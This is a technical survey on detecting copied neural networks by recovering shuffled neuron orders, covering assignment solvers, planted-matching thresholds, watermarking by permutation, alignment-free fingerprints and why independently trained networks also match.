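The count stayed at 896 until training ended at 12 billion tokens. Nobody had shuffled the coordinates, but an exact assignment solver isn't biased toward the order in the file, so the counts are a fair measure of recovery. The new embeddings contained nothing from the old ones, but the rest of the network still used the old coordinates, so training pushed the new embeddings to fit them. Replacing the embedding table is therefore a poor way to hide the order of the stream's coordinates, at least if the copier wants the model to work well again.

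### Time and memory

The score table grows with the square of the layer's width, and the worst-case solving time grows with the cube of the width. The table below compares the residual stream of Llama 3.1-8B, one of its MLP layers, and an MLP layer of Llama 3 70B.

| Width | Scores | Memory at 32 bits per score | Worst-case time, relative to 14,336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 17 million | 0.07 GB | 0.02 |
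| 14,336 | 206 million | 0.8 GB | 1 |
| 28,672 | 822 million | 3.3 GB | 8 |

SciPy's solver uses 64-bit numbers, which doubles the memory. An ordinary workstation can handle these sizes because the auditor can discard each layer's table before starting the next.

Filling the table for 14,336 units with 3 × 4,096 weights each takes about 2.5 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in around a second. The assignment is harder to speed up on a graphics card because each step depends on earlier ones.

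Zeng and colleagues report that AWM's entire comparison finishes within 30 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The only large assignment problem in that comparison is for the stream, so the time for MLP layers has to be estimated. If a stream of 4,096 coordinates took the full 30 seconds, one 14,336-unit layer would take about 21 minutes under cubic growth. Scaling up Chu and colleagues' timing for tables of up to 64 by 64 gives about 6 minutes. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that a single layer would take minutes even in the worst case, and the 32 layers can run in parallel.

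MDIR's MLP step is slower than it needs to be. Zhang and Goldstein say that computing the orthogonal matrix for 14,000 to 20,000 units is slow, and they suggest using only one of the three projections to save time. Once the residual stream is aligned, matching with the plain table C avoids that computation and uses all three projections.

Often the auditor can skip the solver. Zhang and Goldstein suggest finding the largest entry in each row and checking whether these entries all fall in different columns. If they do, pairing each row with the column of its largest entry is optimal, because no pairing can total more than the sum of the row maxima. The check takes one pass over the table. The auditor can compute 1,024 rows at a time, using about 59 MB, and keep only the position of each maximum.

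An exact copy without duplicate or silent units passes this check if the auditor first scales each unit's weights to a common length. Exact solvers are also fast on such a table. SciPy's shortest-path search for each row ends as soon as it reaches a free column, so the total work grows with the square of the width instead of the cube.

If two rows have their highest score in the same column, nearest-neighbor pairing can be wrong even for a pair with the highest score in both its row and its column, such as 1–a in the first assignment example. An auditor can still avoid solving the full assignment problem by keeping, say, each unit's 50 best candidates. This reduces 206 million scores to about 717,000, which a solver for sparse tables can handle easily. The auditor can then use the solver's row and column labels to check the omitted scores. If no score in the full table exceeds the sum of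 its row and column labels, the pairing from the shortlist is also the best one overall.

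## How much retraining a hidden permutation survives

An exact solver always finds the highest-scoring pairing, but enough retraining can make a wrong pairing score higher than the true one. Statisticians have worked out when this happens for random vectors. They call the problem planted matching or database alignment, and it also arises in tracking particles between video frames and linking anonymous film ratings to public profiles.

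### The planted-matching model

A layer of the original model has n units, and each unit's weights form a vector x of d numbers. The mathematical model treats these numbers as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Retraining turns each x into

y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) z,

where z is fresh noise with the same distribution. The copier then puts the n vectors y in a random order. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between a weight's old and new values. When d is large, it is also close to the cosine similarity between a unit and its true counterpart.

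*Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings* (Kunisky and Niles-Weed, 2021) uses the equivalent form y = x + σz, where σ is the size of the random change relative to the size of the weights. In this form, ρ = 1/√(1 + σ²), so a change as large as the weights (σ = 1) gives ρ = 0.71.

The likelihood of an order π is proportional to

exp(−Σ ‖xᵢ − y_π(i)‖² / 2σ²).

The most likely order therefore has the smallest total squared distance, or equivalently the largest total inner product, so the auditor can find it with a linear assignment solver without knowing σ. If all orders are equally likely beforehand, no other method has a better chance of recovering the whole permutation.

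### The noise floor

Two unrelated vectors of length d have a cosine similarity near zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The best of n unrelated candidates scores much higher. A normal variable exceeds t standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), so the best candidate reaches about the t for which n·e^(−t²/2) = 1. That gives t = √(2 ln n) and a cosine similarity of about

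√(2 ln n / d).

This similarity is the noise floor. When n is large, an optimal one-to-one matching between two sets of unrelated vectors has an average similarity close to it, even though not every unit can get its best candidate.

Once ρ passes the floor, at around ρ²d = 2 ln n, most true counterparts outscore all the wrong candidates, and recovery of nearly all units begins. Information theory gives the same threshold, because picking one candidate out of n takes ln n nats, and a true pair of vectors shares about ρ²d/2 nats when ρ is small.

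Error-free recovery needs more, because a single mistake among n units spoils it. The simplest mistake swaps the partners of two units. The correct pairing of those two units leads the swapped one by 2ρd on average, with a standard deviation of about 2√d, so noise has to overcome a lead of ρ√d standard deviations. There are about n²/2 possible swaps, and the most extreme of that many normal variables reaches about √(4 ln n). The solver therefore avoids every harmful swap once

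ρ²d > 4 ln n.

Longer cycles of wrong pairs give the same condition. For vectors much longer than ln n, *The broken sample problem revisited* (Jiao, Wu and Xu, 2026) lists both thresholds, 2 ln n for matching nearly all units and 4 ln n for matching all of them.

### Two layer sizes

An MLP in the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 11,008 units, each with 4,096 gate weights. In the smallest GPT-2, an MLP has 3,072 units with 768 incoming weights each.

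| | n = 11,008, d = 4,096 | n = 3,072, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 0.067 | 0.14 |
| Similarity for error-free recovery | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| Random change that lowers ρ to the noise floor | 15 times the weights | 7 times the weights |
| Largest random change with error-free recovery | 10 times the weights | 5 times the weights |

In the larger layer, the assignment solver should therefore make no mistakes until the random change is about ten times as large as the weights. At that point, less than 1% of the variance of the copy's weights comes from the original, and the model would have stopped working long before. When the change is only as large as the weights, a true pair's score is 45 standard deviations above zero.

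Adding the up and down projections triples d to 12,288, which lowers the noise floor to 0.039 and the error-free level to 0.055. That error-free level corresponds to a random change 18 times as large as the weights.

Recovery tolerates much less random change when the vectors are very short. For a fixed small d, Kunisky and Niles-Weed prove that error-free recovery requires σ to be well below n^(−2/d). For 512 units with two incoming weights each, n^(−2/d) is about 0.002, so a random change of a fraction of a percent can cause errors.

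These thresholds apply in the limit of very large n, and the transition in real layers is more gradual. The table gives the expected share of units whose true counterpart scores highest in its row, for random vectors with n = 11,008 and d = 4,096.

| True similarity ρ | True counterpart scores highest |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 26% |
| 0.067 | 66% |
| 0.08 | 88% |
| 0.095 | 98% |

The noise floor formula also gives a slightly high value at this size, 0.067. The expected best score among 11,008 unrelated candidates is about 0.061.

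### Between the two thresholds

*Gaussian Database Alignment and Gaussian Planted Matching* (Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash, 2023) compares three ways to use the score table. One solves the assignment problem, another takes the best column in each row even if rows share a column, and the last accepts every pair above a fixed score. All three recover nearly all units once ρ²d reaches about 2 ln n. Their guarantees of error-free recovery start at 4 ln n for the assignment solver, 8 ln n for the best column in each row and 11.7 ln n for the fixed cutoff. For the larger layer, these thresholds correspond to similarities of 0.095, 0.135 and 0.163.

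The solver therefore helps mainly by removing the last errors. Above a similarity of about 0.135, the row maxima usually all fall in different columns, so the auditor can skip the solver.

This advantage disappears if the original has many units that the copy lacks, as happens after pruning. A surplus unit can replace a true counterpart without changing any other pair. The correct match then leads by only ρ√(d/2) standard deviations of the noise, and error-free assignment needs about 8 ln n. The threshold for recovering nearly all units stays at 2 ln n as long as the surplus is no larger than the copy.

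### Below the noise floor

Until recently, it was unclear whether any method could recover a smaller share of the units below the noise floor. Wee, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) ruled this out for the limit of large n in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions*. If ρ²d stays below 2 ln n by a constant factor, no method can recover any fixed positive share, however much computing power it uses. The best estimate of the original vector behind a copy is then hardly better than the average of all the originals.

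This settled a conjecture by Kunisky and Niles-Weed that the solver gets a fixed share of units wrong everywhere below 4 ln n. The conjecture is true below 2 ln n, but Dai and colleagues had already disproved it between 2 ln n and 4 ln n, where the share of errors tends to zero. Ahmad Yarandi and Ganassali (2026) independently proved an equivalent result in *Sharp Statistical Thresholds for Attributed Gaussian Graph Matching*.

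An auditor can still recover part of the permutation just below the theorem's floor. For 11,008 units, ln n is only 9.3, and the table above shows 26% recovery at a similarity of 0.05. That share shrinks only slowly as layers get wider.

Additional copies can lower the threshold. Wee and colleagues consider K vectors per unit, all noisy versions of the same hidden original, as when several developers independently retrain one unreleased model. Their method recovers nearly all units when the correlation ρ between copies satisfies ρ²d > K/(K − 1) · ln n. With three copies, the required ρ for the larger layer falls from 0.067 to 0.058. The method then has to score every possible triple of units by adding its three pairwise inner products, and 11,008 units give 1.3 trillion triples.

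### Detecting a relation without recovering the order

An auditor can sometimes tell that two sets of vectors are related without being able to pair them, because recovering the permutation requires finding each unit's match among n candidates rather than making a single yes-or-no decision.

An auditor can test whether the two sets are related without matching them, by adding up the vectors in each set and comparing the sums, which don't depend on order. If the sets are related, corresponding entries of the two sums have correlation ρ, and the cosine similarity of the sums is about ρ, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, a similarity of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. That is fairly strong evidence of a relation, even though matching individual vectors at that correlation would get most pairs wrong.

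Jiao and colleagues prove that reliable detection requires ρ²d to grow without bound, but the growth can be arbitrarily slow and the requirement has no ln n factor. Adding units to a layer does not help this test, because the sums still have only d entries, but adding layers does help. If 32 layers gave independent evidence, a similarity of 0.01 in each would put the combined score 3.6 standard deviations from zero.

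The calculation assumes that unrelated vectors have zero similarity on average. Real weight vectors may share an average direction even when they are unrelated, so an auditor can't assume these standard deviations are accurate.

### When rows and columns are both reordered

The simplest mathematical version of this problem, which arises in the inner layers of a plain network, applies the same permutation to the rows and columns of a symmetric n × n matrix. Finding the most likely permutation is then a quadratic assignment problem, in which each pair's score depends on the other pairs.

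Ganassali (2021), in *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights*, proves that error-free recovery is possible above nρ² = 4 ln n and impossible below it. Detection has the same threshold. *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching* (2021) shows that just above the threshold, the most likely permutation has no errors, while just below it, no method recovers any fixed share of the units.

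Counting information explains the threshold. Identifying one of n! orders takes about n ln n nats. A symmetric matrix has about n²/2 distinct entries, each with about ρ²/2 nats of shared information, and setting n²ρ²/4 equal to n ln n gives nρ² = 4 ln n. An ordinary square matrix with separate row and column permutations has about twice as many distinct entries and requires twice as much information, so the same count suggests the same threshold. For n = 512, the threshold is a similarity of about 0.22, which corresponds to a random change 4.4 times as large as the weights.

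Efficient algorithms have much weaker guarantees. In *Spectral Graph Matching and Regularized Quadratic Relaxations I*, Fan, Mao and colleagues (2019) treat rectangular matrices with separate row and column permutations. Their method compares every singular vector of one matrix with every singular vector of the other, giving more weight to pairs with similar singular values. Solving an assignment problem on the resulting table gives the row order, and solving another then gives the column order. They prove that this works for random changes up to about 1/((ln n)² ln ln n) of the weights' size. Ignoring an unknown constant, that is about 1.4% for n = 512.

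Relaxing the permutation to a soft matrix also has limits. Massoulié (2025), in *Computational thresholds in high-dimensional statistics*, reports that for one standard relaxation, the soft matrix is close to the true permutation for changes below about 1/n and far from it for changes above about 1/√n. For n = 512, these thresholds are about 0.2% and 4%. Even when the soft matrix is far from the true permutation, rounding still gives the right permutation if the true entry is the largest in each row. The proof by Fan and colleagues relies on this.

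Ding and Li (2022), in *A polynomial time iterative algorithm for matching Gaussian matrices with non-vanishing correlation*, give an algorithm that recovers the whole permutation in polynomial time for any fixed ρ above zero. It tries every possible guess for the partners of a few units, called seeds, and uses each guess to gather weak evidence about the other units. The power of n in the running time grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, and the constants in the proof are so large that the algorithm is only of theoretical interest.

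The statistical threshold approaches zero as n grows, which leaves a possibly unavoidable gap between what is possible in principle and what known efficient algorithms achieve. In *Low-Degree Hardness of Detection for Correlated Erdős-Rényi Graphs*, Ding, Du and Li (2023) give evidence that tests that compute a polynomial of the matrix entries cannot detect a relation when the polynomial's degree is at most about 1/ρ. Polynomial tests capture many of the best known efficient methods. *Sample Complexity of Correlation Detection in Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2026) cites similar evidence against efficient detection when ρ² is below one over some power of ln n. Both results concern random graphs, whose edges are either present or absent, and neither proves that no efficient algorithm exists.

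Neural networks usually avoid this difficulty because their inputs have a known order. This makes matching the first layer a one-sided problem, and its matched units then serve as seeds for the next layer. If a share q of the neighboring units is matched correctly, a true pair's similarity falls to about qρ. For a layer with 512 incoming weights per unit and a retrained copy with ρ = 0.9, matching a quarter of the neighbors correctly gives a similarity of 0.225, which is just enough for error-free recovery.

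An auditor can also combine both kinds of evidence. In a transformer, the embedding table gives each residual stream coordinate a vector with entries in a known order, while the rows and columns of the product QᵀK both follow the stream's order. Ahmad Yarandi and Ganassali analyze a symmetric version of this combination. For nearly complete recovery at small correlations, the two contributions add up. If the matrix has half the signal it would need alone and the vectors have three quarters of what they would need alone, the total exceeds one and recovery succeeds.

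### Where real networks depart from the model

The random model has almost no similar units within a layer, but trained networks can have near-duplicates. If two original units have cosine similarity c, noise swaps their partners only when it exceeds √((1 − c)d)/σ standard deviations. When d = 4,096 and the random change is as large as the weights (σ = 1), two units with a similarity of 0.999 have about a 2% chance of being swapped. At 0.9999 the chance rises to 26%, and for exact duplicates it is 50%, however small the change. Near-duplicates can therefore cause a few errors even when the rest of the layer is far above the error-free level.

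The weights within a unit are not independent either. If they vary mainly along a few directions, unrelated units have more similar vectors than the formula predicts. If each unit has the equivalent of only 256 independent weights, the floor for 11,008 units rises from 0.067 to 0.27. An auditor can estimate the floor by measuring the standard deviation of scores between unrelated units, rather than assuming it is 1/√d, and multiplying it by √(2 ln n).

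*Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash, 2019) states its guarantee of error-free matching in terms of mutual information, so the guarantee also covers correlated and unequal coordinates. Achieving this requires knowing the correlations and weighting the coordinates accordingly, which a plain inner product does not do.

Large weights also seem to matter more than small ones. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that removing the smallest weights had no effect on weight matching between independently trained networks, while removing random weights made it worse. If this also holds for copies, d overstates how many weights contribute to a match.

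Training changes weights systematically, and some of these changes harm matching less than random noise does. If retraining adds the same vector v to every unit's weights, each score in row i changes by the same amount, xᵢ·v, so the assignment with the highest total inner product stays the same no matter how large v is.

Low-rank fine-tuning, a common way to save memory, changes a weight matrix W along only a few directions. The auditor can find these directions before knowing the order of the units, because WᵀW doesn't depend on the order of W's rows. If the change has rank 16, the difference between the two models' WᵀW has rank at most 32. When the rows have length 4,096, removing these directions leaves at least 4,064 in which the two models' rows for the same unit still agree exactly.

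Other systematic changes disrupt matching more than noise does. For example, rotating the residual stream can make true pairs no more similar than unrelated ones, even without retraining.

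## Measured recovery on copied models

The random-vector formulas predict that a planted permutation can still be recovered after far more retraining than anyone would apply to a model they want to keep using. Weight matching recovers almost all of the permutation on exact copies, so the more informative experiments shuffle a model, train or compress it further, and check the recovered order against the true one. Their results so far agree with the prediction, though most of these experiments test fairly mild changes.

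### A message stored in the order of the units

The largest such experiment comes from work on watermarking. A developer who gives the same model to many customers may want to know which of them leaked it. *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving each customer's copy a different order of units, so that the order identifies the customer.

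Llama 3.2-1B can hold 33 permutations: one for the residual stream and two for each of its 16 blocks (one for the MLP units and one for the attention heads). A Reed-Solomon code turns the customer's identifier into 33 symbols, with enough redundancy to restore the identifier if some symbols are damaged. Each symbol selects a permutation from a numbered list of orders in which no unit keeps its original place. The list contains a tiny fraction of all possible orders, so an altered permutation almost never matches an entry, and the developer can tell it is damaged. In this model, one intact permutation is enough to restore the identifier.

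The developer reads the message by comparing the copy with the original weights, starting with the residual stream. Each remaining permutation is then a separate linear assignment problem, which pairs units to minimize the total Euclidean distance between their weights. For heads, the distance is the sum of the distances between corresponding columns of their value matrices.

Luan and colleagues prove that this method recovers the whole permutation if the smallest distance between two units in the original is more than twice the largest change to any unit. Each changed unit is then less than half that smallest distance from its true match and more than half from every other unit. For independent random weights, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 70% of a unit's length in any direction. Random changes can be much larger without causing errors. A single pair of near-duplicate units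 weakens the guarantee for the entire layer. If two units have a cosine similarity of 0.999, the guarantee covers changes of only about 2%.

Luan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, Llama 2-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Ministral-8B, which together hold 350 permutations. They shuffled the models, compressed or fine-tuned them, and then read the permutations back.

| Change after shuffling | Settings | Wrong permutations per setting, out of 350 |
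|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits per weight | 0 |
| Pruning (SparseGPT and Wanda) | 50% and 70% of weights set to zero | 0 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1, 5, 10 and 50 million tokens | 0 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 100 million tokens | 1 |

A permutation counts as wrong if even one pair of units is swapped. The six models have about 2.3 million MLP units in total, and the solver placed every unit correctly in 12 of the 13 settings. The paper does not report how many units were misplaced in the one failure. Its results table lists the failure under Llama 3.2-1B, but its text attributes it to Llama 3.1-8B.

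The fine-tuning results are less impressive than the token counts suggest, partly because low-rank fine-tuning leaves most of the evidence for matching intact. The training text, WikiText-2, also has only about two million words, so 100 million tokens means dozens of passes over the same articles. Luan and colleagues report that this severely damaged the models. The experiment shows that the neuron order can persist even after this kind of training has left the model no longer useful, but it does not test full fine-tuning on a large new dataset.

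They also disguised the shuffled copies by rescaling the normalization steps by factors between 0.1 and 10 and by rotating the queries and keys. Ten repetitions on every permutation produced no errors. They did not test a general mixing of the value coordinates, which would disrupt the comparison of value matrices. That might make the head orders impossible to recover, but the MLP units and the residual stream could still be matched.

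A copier can erase the customer's identifier by shuffling everything again. In two million attempts on each of the two Llama 3.2 models, this never produced another valid identifier, so a copier is very unlikely to frame a different customer by chance. An auditor can still tell where the model came from, because the solver recovers the combined order of both shuffles as easily as the first one alone, and the copy still matches the original.

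The shuffled copies' outputs differed slightly from the originals' because 16-bit arithmetic rounds its results, and the order of addition affects the rounding. The most likely next token changed in 0.13% to 1.45% of cases for five of the models and in 7.7% for Gemma-7B. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.001. An auditor should therefore not treat small differences in output as evidence against an exact shuffle.

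### The missing curve for large models

A full recovery curve would plot the share of correctly placed units against the amount of retraining. *Find the Lady* (2023) defines suitable measures for both. Its tests shuffle a network's neurons, modify the network, and use cosine similarity to put the neurons back in order. Ψ is the recovery rate, and Θ is the number of fine-tuning epochs (passes over the training data) divided by the number in the original training. Twenty more epochs after an original run of 200 would give Θ = 0.1. The fine-tuning resumes the original training, so Θ does not capture the effect of switching to different data. The paper also considers Gaussian noise, pruning and quantization.

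*Training Leaves Traces* includes a related test with an alignment method based on Git Re-Basin. The networks were small residual MLPs with 16 blocks, trained for 120 epochs on synthetic tasks. Some copies had their units shuffled and rescaled by factors between 0.1 and 10, and were trained for five more epochs (Θ ≈ 0.04). The method solved one assignment problem per block and corrected for the rescaling. Its scores still separated every related pair from every unrelated one, and the gap between the two groups' average scores shrank only slightly, from 48 to 45 standard deviations. This suggests that the method matched most units correctly, but the paper reports similarity scores, not a recovery rate.

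*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that run on users' devices, compared weight directions with those of the public base model and recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. The tests covered ViT-Base, BERT-Base, GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL. The 98% refers to the recovered weights, so it is not directly comparable with the share of units a method places correctly.

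No one appears to have published a recovery curve for a large language model that was shuffled and then fully retrained. The watermark tests come closest, but their recovery stays so near 100% that they do not show where it begins to fail. Zhang and Goldstein counted correct matches during training, but only for the residual stream of a small model that had not been shuffled.

Public models give a rough idea of what such a curve might look like. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* compares Llama 2-7B with six models that other developers trained from it. Nobody is known to have shuffled the neurons in these models, so the cosine similarity between corresponding weights, without any matching, measures how far training has moved them.

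| Derived model | Further training tokens | Weight cosine with Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.998 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.999 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.928 |
| Code Llama-7B | 500 billion | 0.533 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.508 |

For MLP layers of this width, the random-vector model predicts error-free recovery above a similarity of about 0.1. Even Llemma's similarity is well above that, so a shuffle of its units would probably still be recoverable after 700 billion tokens of further training. This is an extrapolation, not a measured recovery rate, and a similarity averaged over all weights can hide units that changed much more than the rest.

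Published values for the same comparison differ widely. *SELF* reprints cosines from an earlier paper, which reported 0.025 for WizardMath and about 0.01 for both Code Llama and Llemma. Those low values may come from misaligned weights. Some of these models have larger vocabularies than Llama 2, and if a program joins all the weights into one long vector, an extra row in the embedding table shifts everything after it. A cosine of 0.025 is also implausible for WizardMath because it had little further training.

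The higher value for Code Llama has some independent support. *Training Leaves Traces* compares products of two weight matrices and reports a similarity of 0.336 between Code Llama and Llama 2. If each matrix has a similarity of ρ to its original and the changes are roughly random, the products have a similarity of about ρ², so ρ is about 0.58, close to the 0.533 in the table.

### Scores that reordering cannot change

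An auditor who only wants to know whether two models are related can use an alignment-free score instead of recovering the permutation. Plain cosine similarity between weights is unsuitable because a shuffled derivative can score lower than an unrelated model. *Training Leaves Traces* shuffled the MLP units of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their weight cosine with the base model fell by between 0.93 and 0.99, to less than 0.07 in every case. Two unshuffled pairs of independently trained models scored 0.09 and 0.16.

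**The residual signature** of *Training Leaves Traces* avoids this by multiplying the matrices on either side of the hidden units. In a gated MLP, the product of the down and up projections is the same before and after a shuffle, since

(DPᵀ)(PU) = DU.

Rescaling a unit's up and down weights by reciprocal factors also leaves the product of the up and down matrices unchanged. Training tends to give these products a component along the identity matrix, even in unrelated models. The method removes this component by subtracting the average diagonal entry from each diagonal entry, then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' resulting matrices, block by block. On small GPT-2 models, this removal lowered the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Shuffling the MLP units of the four large models changed the score by less than 10⁻⁷.

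The signature still depends on the order of the residual stream. If a copier reorders the stream with a permutation S, the product M = DU becomes SMSᵀ, and an entry-by-entry comparison fails. An auditor therefore has to align the stream first, but doesn't have to align the hidden units.

**SELF** still works when the stream is reordered. For each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of QᵀK and the 256 largest eigenvalues of QKᵀ, where Q and K are the query and key matrices with all heads stacked. Reordering the stream by a permutation matrix S turns QᵀK into SQᵀKSᵀ, which has the same singular values, and leaves QKᵀ unchanged. An invertible mixing M of the query coordinates, with the matching change to the keys, leaves QᵀK unchanged and turns QKᵀ into MQKᵀM⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Shuffling the MLP has no effect because SELF does not use it.

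In a test on OPT-1.3B, reordering the stream moved the SELF fingerprint by 0.0049, and mixing the queries and keys in eight layers moved it by 0.026. Both changes are tiny compared with 24, the threshold for calling two models unrelated. Retraining moves the fingerprint much further than these changes do. Code Llama and Llemma are about 12.7 from Llama 2-7B, while Mistral-7B, the nearest unrelated model in the comparison, is 34.5 away. The paper reports 99.6% accuracy on the same benchmark where this threshold performed best, so that figure may be slightly optimistic.

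Moving scales between a normalization step and the next matrix would change both SELF and the residual signature, so the auditor should multiply the scales into that matrix first, as in weight matching.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* computes a trajectory fingerprint from a model's activations instead of its weights. It runs 200 prompts through the model and records the residual stream at the last token after each layer. For every layer, it measures the size of the update relative to the stream, how much that ratio differs from the previous layer's, and how far the stream has moved from its starting point. All three depend only on vector lengths, which reordering does not change.

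The tests applied four kinds of permutation to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with three random seeds each. The fourth kind, shown in the last row of the table, combines the other three.

| Units reordered | Qwen2.5: weight cosine | Qwen2.5: trajectory | Llama 3.1: weight cosine | Llama 3.1: trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP units | 0.590 | 0.997 | 0.372 | 0.997 |
| Attention | 0.555 | 0.997 | 0.775 | 0.998 |
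| Residual stream | 0.474 | 0.997 | 0.043 | 0.997 |
| All of these | 0.094 | 0.997 | 0.043 | 0.997 |

The trajectory score would be exactly 1 without rounding, so these results confirm the algebra and the code. They do not show that this fingerprint is better than other alignment-free scores, several of which came closer to 1 in the same test. The weight cosines depend partly on the architecture. Reordering the stream does not change Qwen2.5's query, key and value biases, which may be why its cosine fell less than Llama's in the third row.

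Retraining hardly affected the trajectory score either. Llemma still scored 0.9995 against Llama 2-7B after 700 billion tokens. In a wider test with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly.

### Attacks on the scores

A copier who knows the method can train the copy to lower its score. In small residual MLPs, *Training Leaves Traces* used this attack to reduce the signature's similarity to the level of an independent model while raising the loss by only 1.5%. The experiment does not show whether the attack would raise the loss as little on a large language model.

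Similar training against the trajectory fingerprint drove the score toward −1 on prompts the attacker had chosen. The score stayed above 0.5 on the model owner's private prompts, even when the attack noticeably damaged the model. The auditor must therefore keep the prompts secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. SELF uses no prompts, and in its own attack tests on Llama 2-7B, the distance from the original stayed below 17 even after the model's performance had deteriorated badly.

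None of these experiments measures how well an attacker could disrupt an assignment-based method by training against it. The attacker would have to make wrong pairs score higher than true ones, for example by creating near-duplicate units, and might not need to make large changes to every unit's weights.

### What the correspondence adds, and what it costs

An alignment-free score gives one number for a pair of models, or one for each pair of layers. Alignment matches each unit to its counterpart, so the auditor can restore the original order of the units and see which ones changed or, in a pruned model, which ones remain. The watermarked copies given to customers differ only in the order of their units, so a score that ignores order is the same for every copy and cannot identify the one that leaked.

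Alignment takes little extra time for a single pair of models. *Training Leaves Traces* reports that its signature is 76 times as fast as alignment on a GPT-2 with 30 million parameters, where the two methods took 5 and 388 milliseconds. On the small MLPs, the signature was only twice as fast, at 0.4 milliseconds versus 0.8. The alignment method, which the paper calls Re-Basin+scale, is the block-by-block alignment from the retraining test, not the full coordinate descent of Git Re-Basin.

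Luan and colleagues' timings are more useful for large models. Recovering all 65 permutations of Llama 3.1-8B took 53 seconds on 25 processor cores and one graphics card. Of these, 32 were for MLP layers with 14,336 units each, so the solver was far faster than the worst-case estimate of several minutes per layer. Llama 2-7B took 34 seconds. Gemma-7B, which has 24,576 units per MLP layer, took 228 seconds because memory limits forced the program to process its layers one at a time. Heavily retrained copies could take longer because the best matches in their score tables are less distinct.

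Alignment time matters more when an auditor has many candidates. Aligning a suspect model with 1,000 known models of the same size would take more than nine hours at 34 seconds each. The auditor would also need the full weights of every candidate, whereas a SELF fingerprint contains only 4,096 numbers and a trajectory fingerprint is less than 0.3 megabytes, even for a model with a trillion parameters. It is sensible to screen the candidates with an alignment-free score first and align the suspect only with the few that stand out.

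## Why independently trained models also match

An assignment solver returns a full pairing even for two sets of random vectors. Because it picks the best of n! possible pairings, the average similarity of the pairs is close to the noise floor instead of zero.

Independently trained models usually match better than random vectors do. Training on similar data tends to produce similar features, a few very large values can dominate a similarity score, and language models with a common vocabulary develop units for the same tokens. An auditor who treats a match from any of these causes as evidence of copying gets a false positive.

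### Picking the best of many candidates

Selection inflates similarity most when the vectors are short, as they are when an auditor compares activations on only a few probe inputs.

A common safeguard is to accept a pair only if each unit is the other's best match, but many pairs can pass this check by chance. In an n × n table of independent random scores, each entry has a 1/(2n − 1) probability of being the largest in both its row and its column. The table has n² entries, so about n/2 pairs pass, or half the units in each network.

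Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of language models from different developers and kept the mutual best matches, which they call Rosetta neurons. To measure the chance level, they repeated the matching after shuffling the text positions in one model's activations, so that each correlation compared unrelated tokens. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, in models with between 40 thousand and 2 million units. If the correlations were independent and random, about half the units in two models of equal size would pair up. The measured count is probably so much lower because a few units were the best match for many others. Untrained networks also produced few pairs, so chance explains very little of the matching between the trained models.

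### Merging models with no common origin

The best-known evidence that independently trained models match comes from the merging experiments of Ainsworth and colleagues. They tested a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and others that the units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered to remove the loss barrier between the networks. In each experiment, they trained two networks from different random weights, with the training data in different orders, and then matched one to the other.

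All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, two ResNets of standard size still had a barrier between them after weight matching, but it shrank as the networks got wider and eventually reached zero. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% compared with averaging the unmatched weights. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would have done better on ImageNet too.

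Two networks can be matched even if they were trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one ResNet on 20% of the CIFAR-100 images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and a second ResNet on the remaining images. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy.

These networks were trained independently and could still be merged, so a successful merge does not show that one network was copied from another. Failure to merge is not evidence of independence either. Ainsworth and colleagues note that their methods may have missed a good permutation, and they cite work that found a barrier even between fine-tuned models.

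Networks become mergeable during training. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find permutations that removed the barrier between simple networks early in training. However, they cite concurrent work that applied the permutation found at the end of training to the initial weights and found no barrier. This suggests that the random starting weights already influence which units will later correspond.

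Wider networks may match better partly because each unit has more candidates to match with. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) treats the units of a layer as random draws from a distribution of weight vectors. This distribution is the same for two networks trained in the same way, so the wider the layer, the more likely each unit is to have a close neighbor in the other network. The paper proves that two sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer can be merged after a permutation with high probability.

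The width needed depends on the dimension of the distribution. If the weight vectors fill k dimensions, with k above 2, the typical distance between matched units shrinks roughly as n^(−1/k). Halving it takes 8 times as many units when k = 3, but about a million times as many when k = 20. Selection can therefore produce close matches only if training confines the units to a few dimensions. In the paper's experiments, this dimension correlated with how well networks merged.

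Transformers are harder to merge, but recent methods have improved the results. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) applied weight matching to models that divide their MLP layers into several experts. For small image transformers with four experts per layer, trained separately on CIFAR-10, matching reduced the average drop in accuracy between two models from 14.2 percentage points to 1.5.

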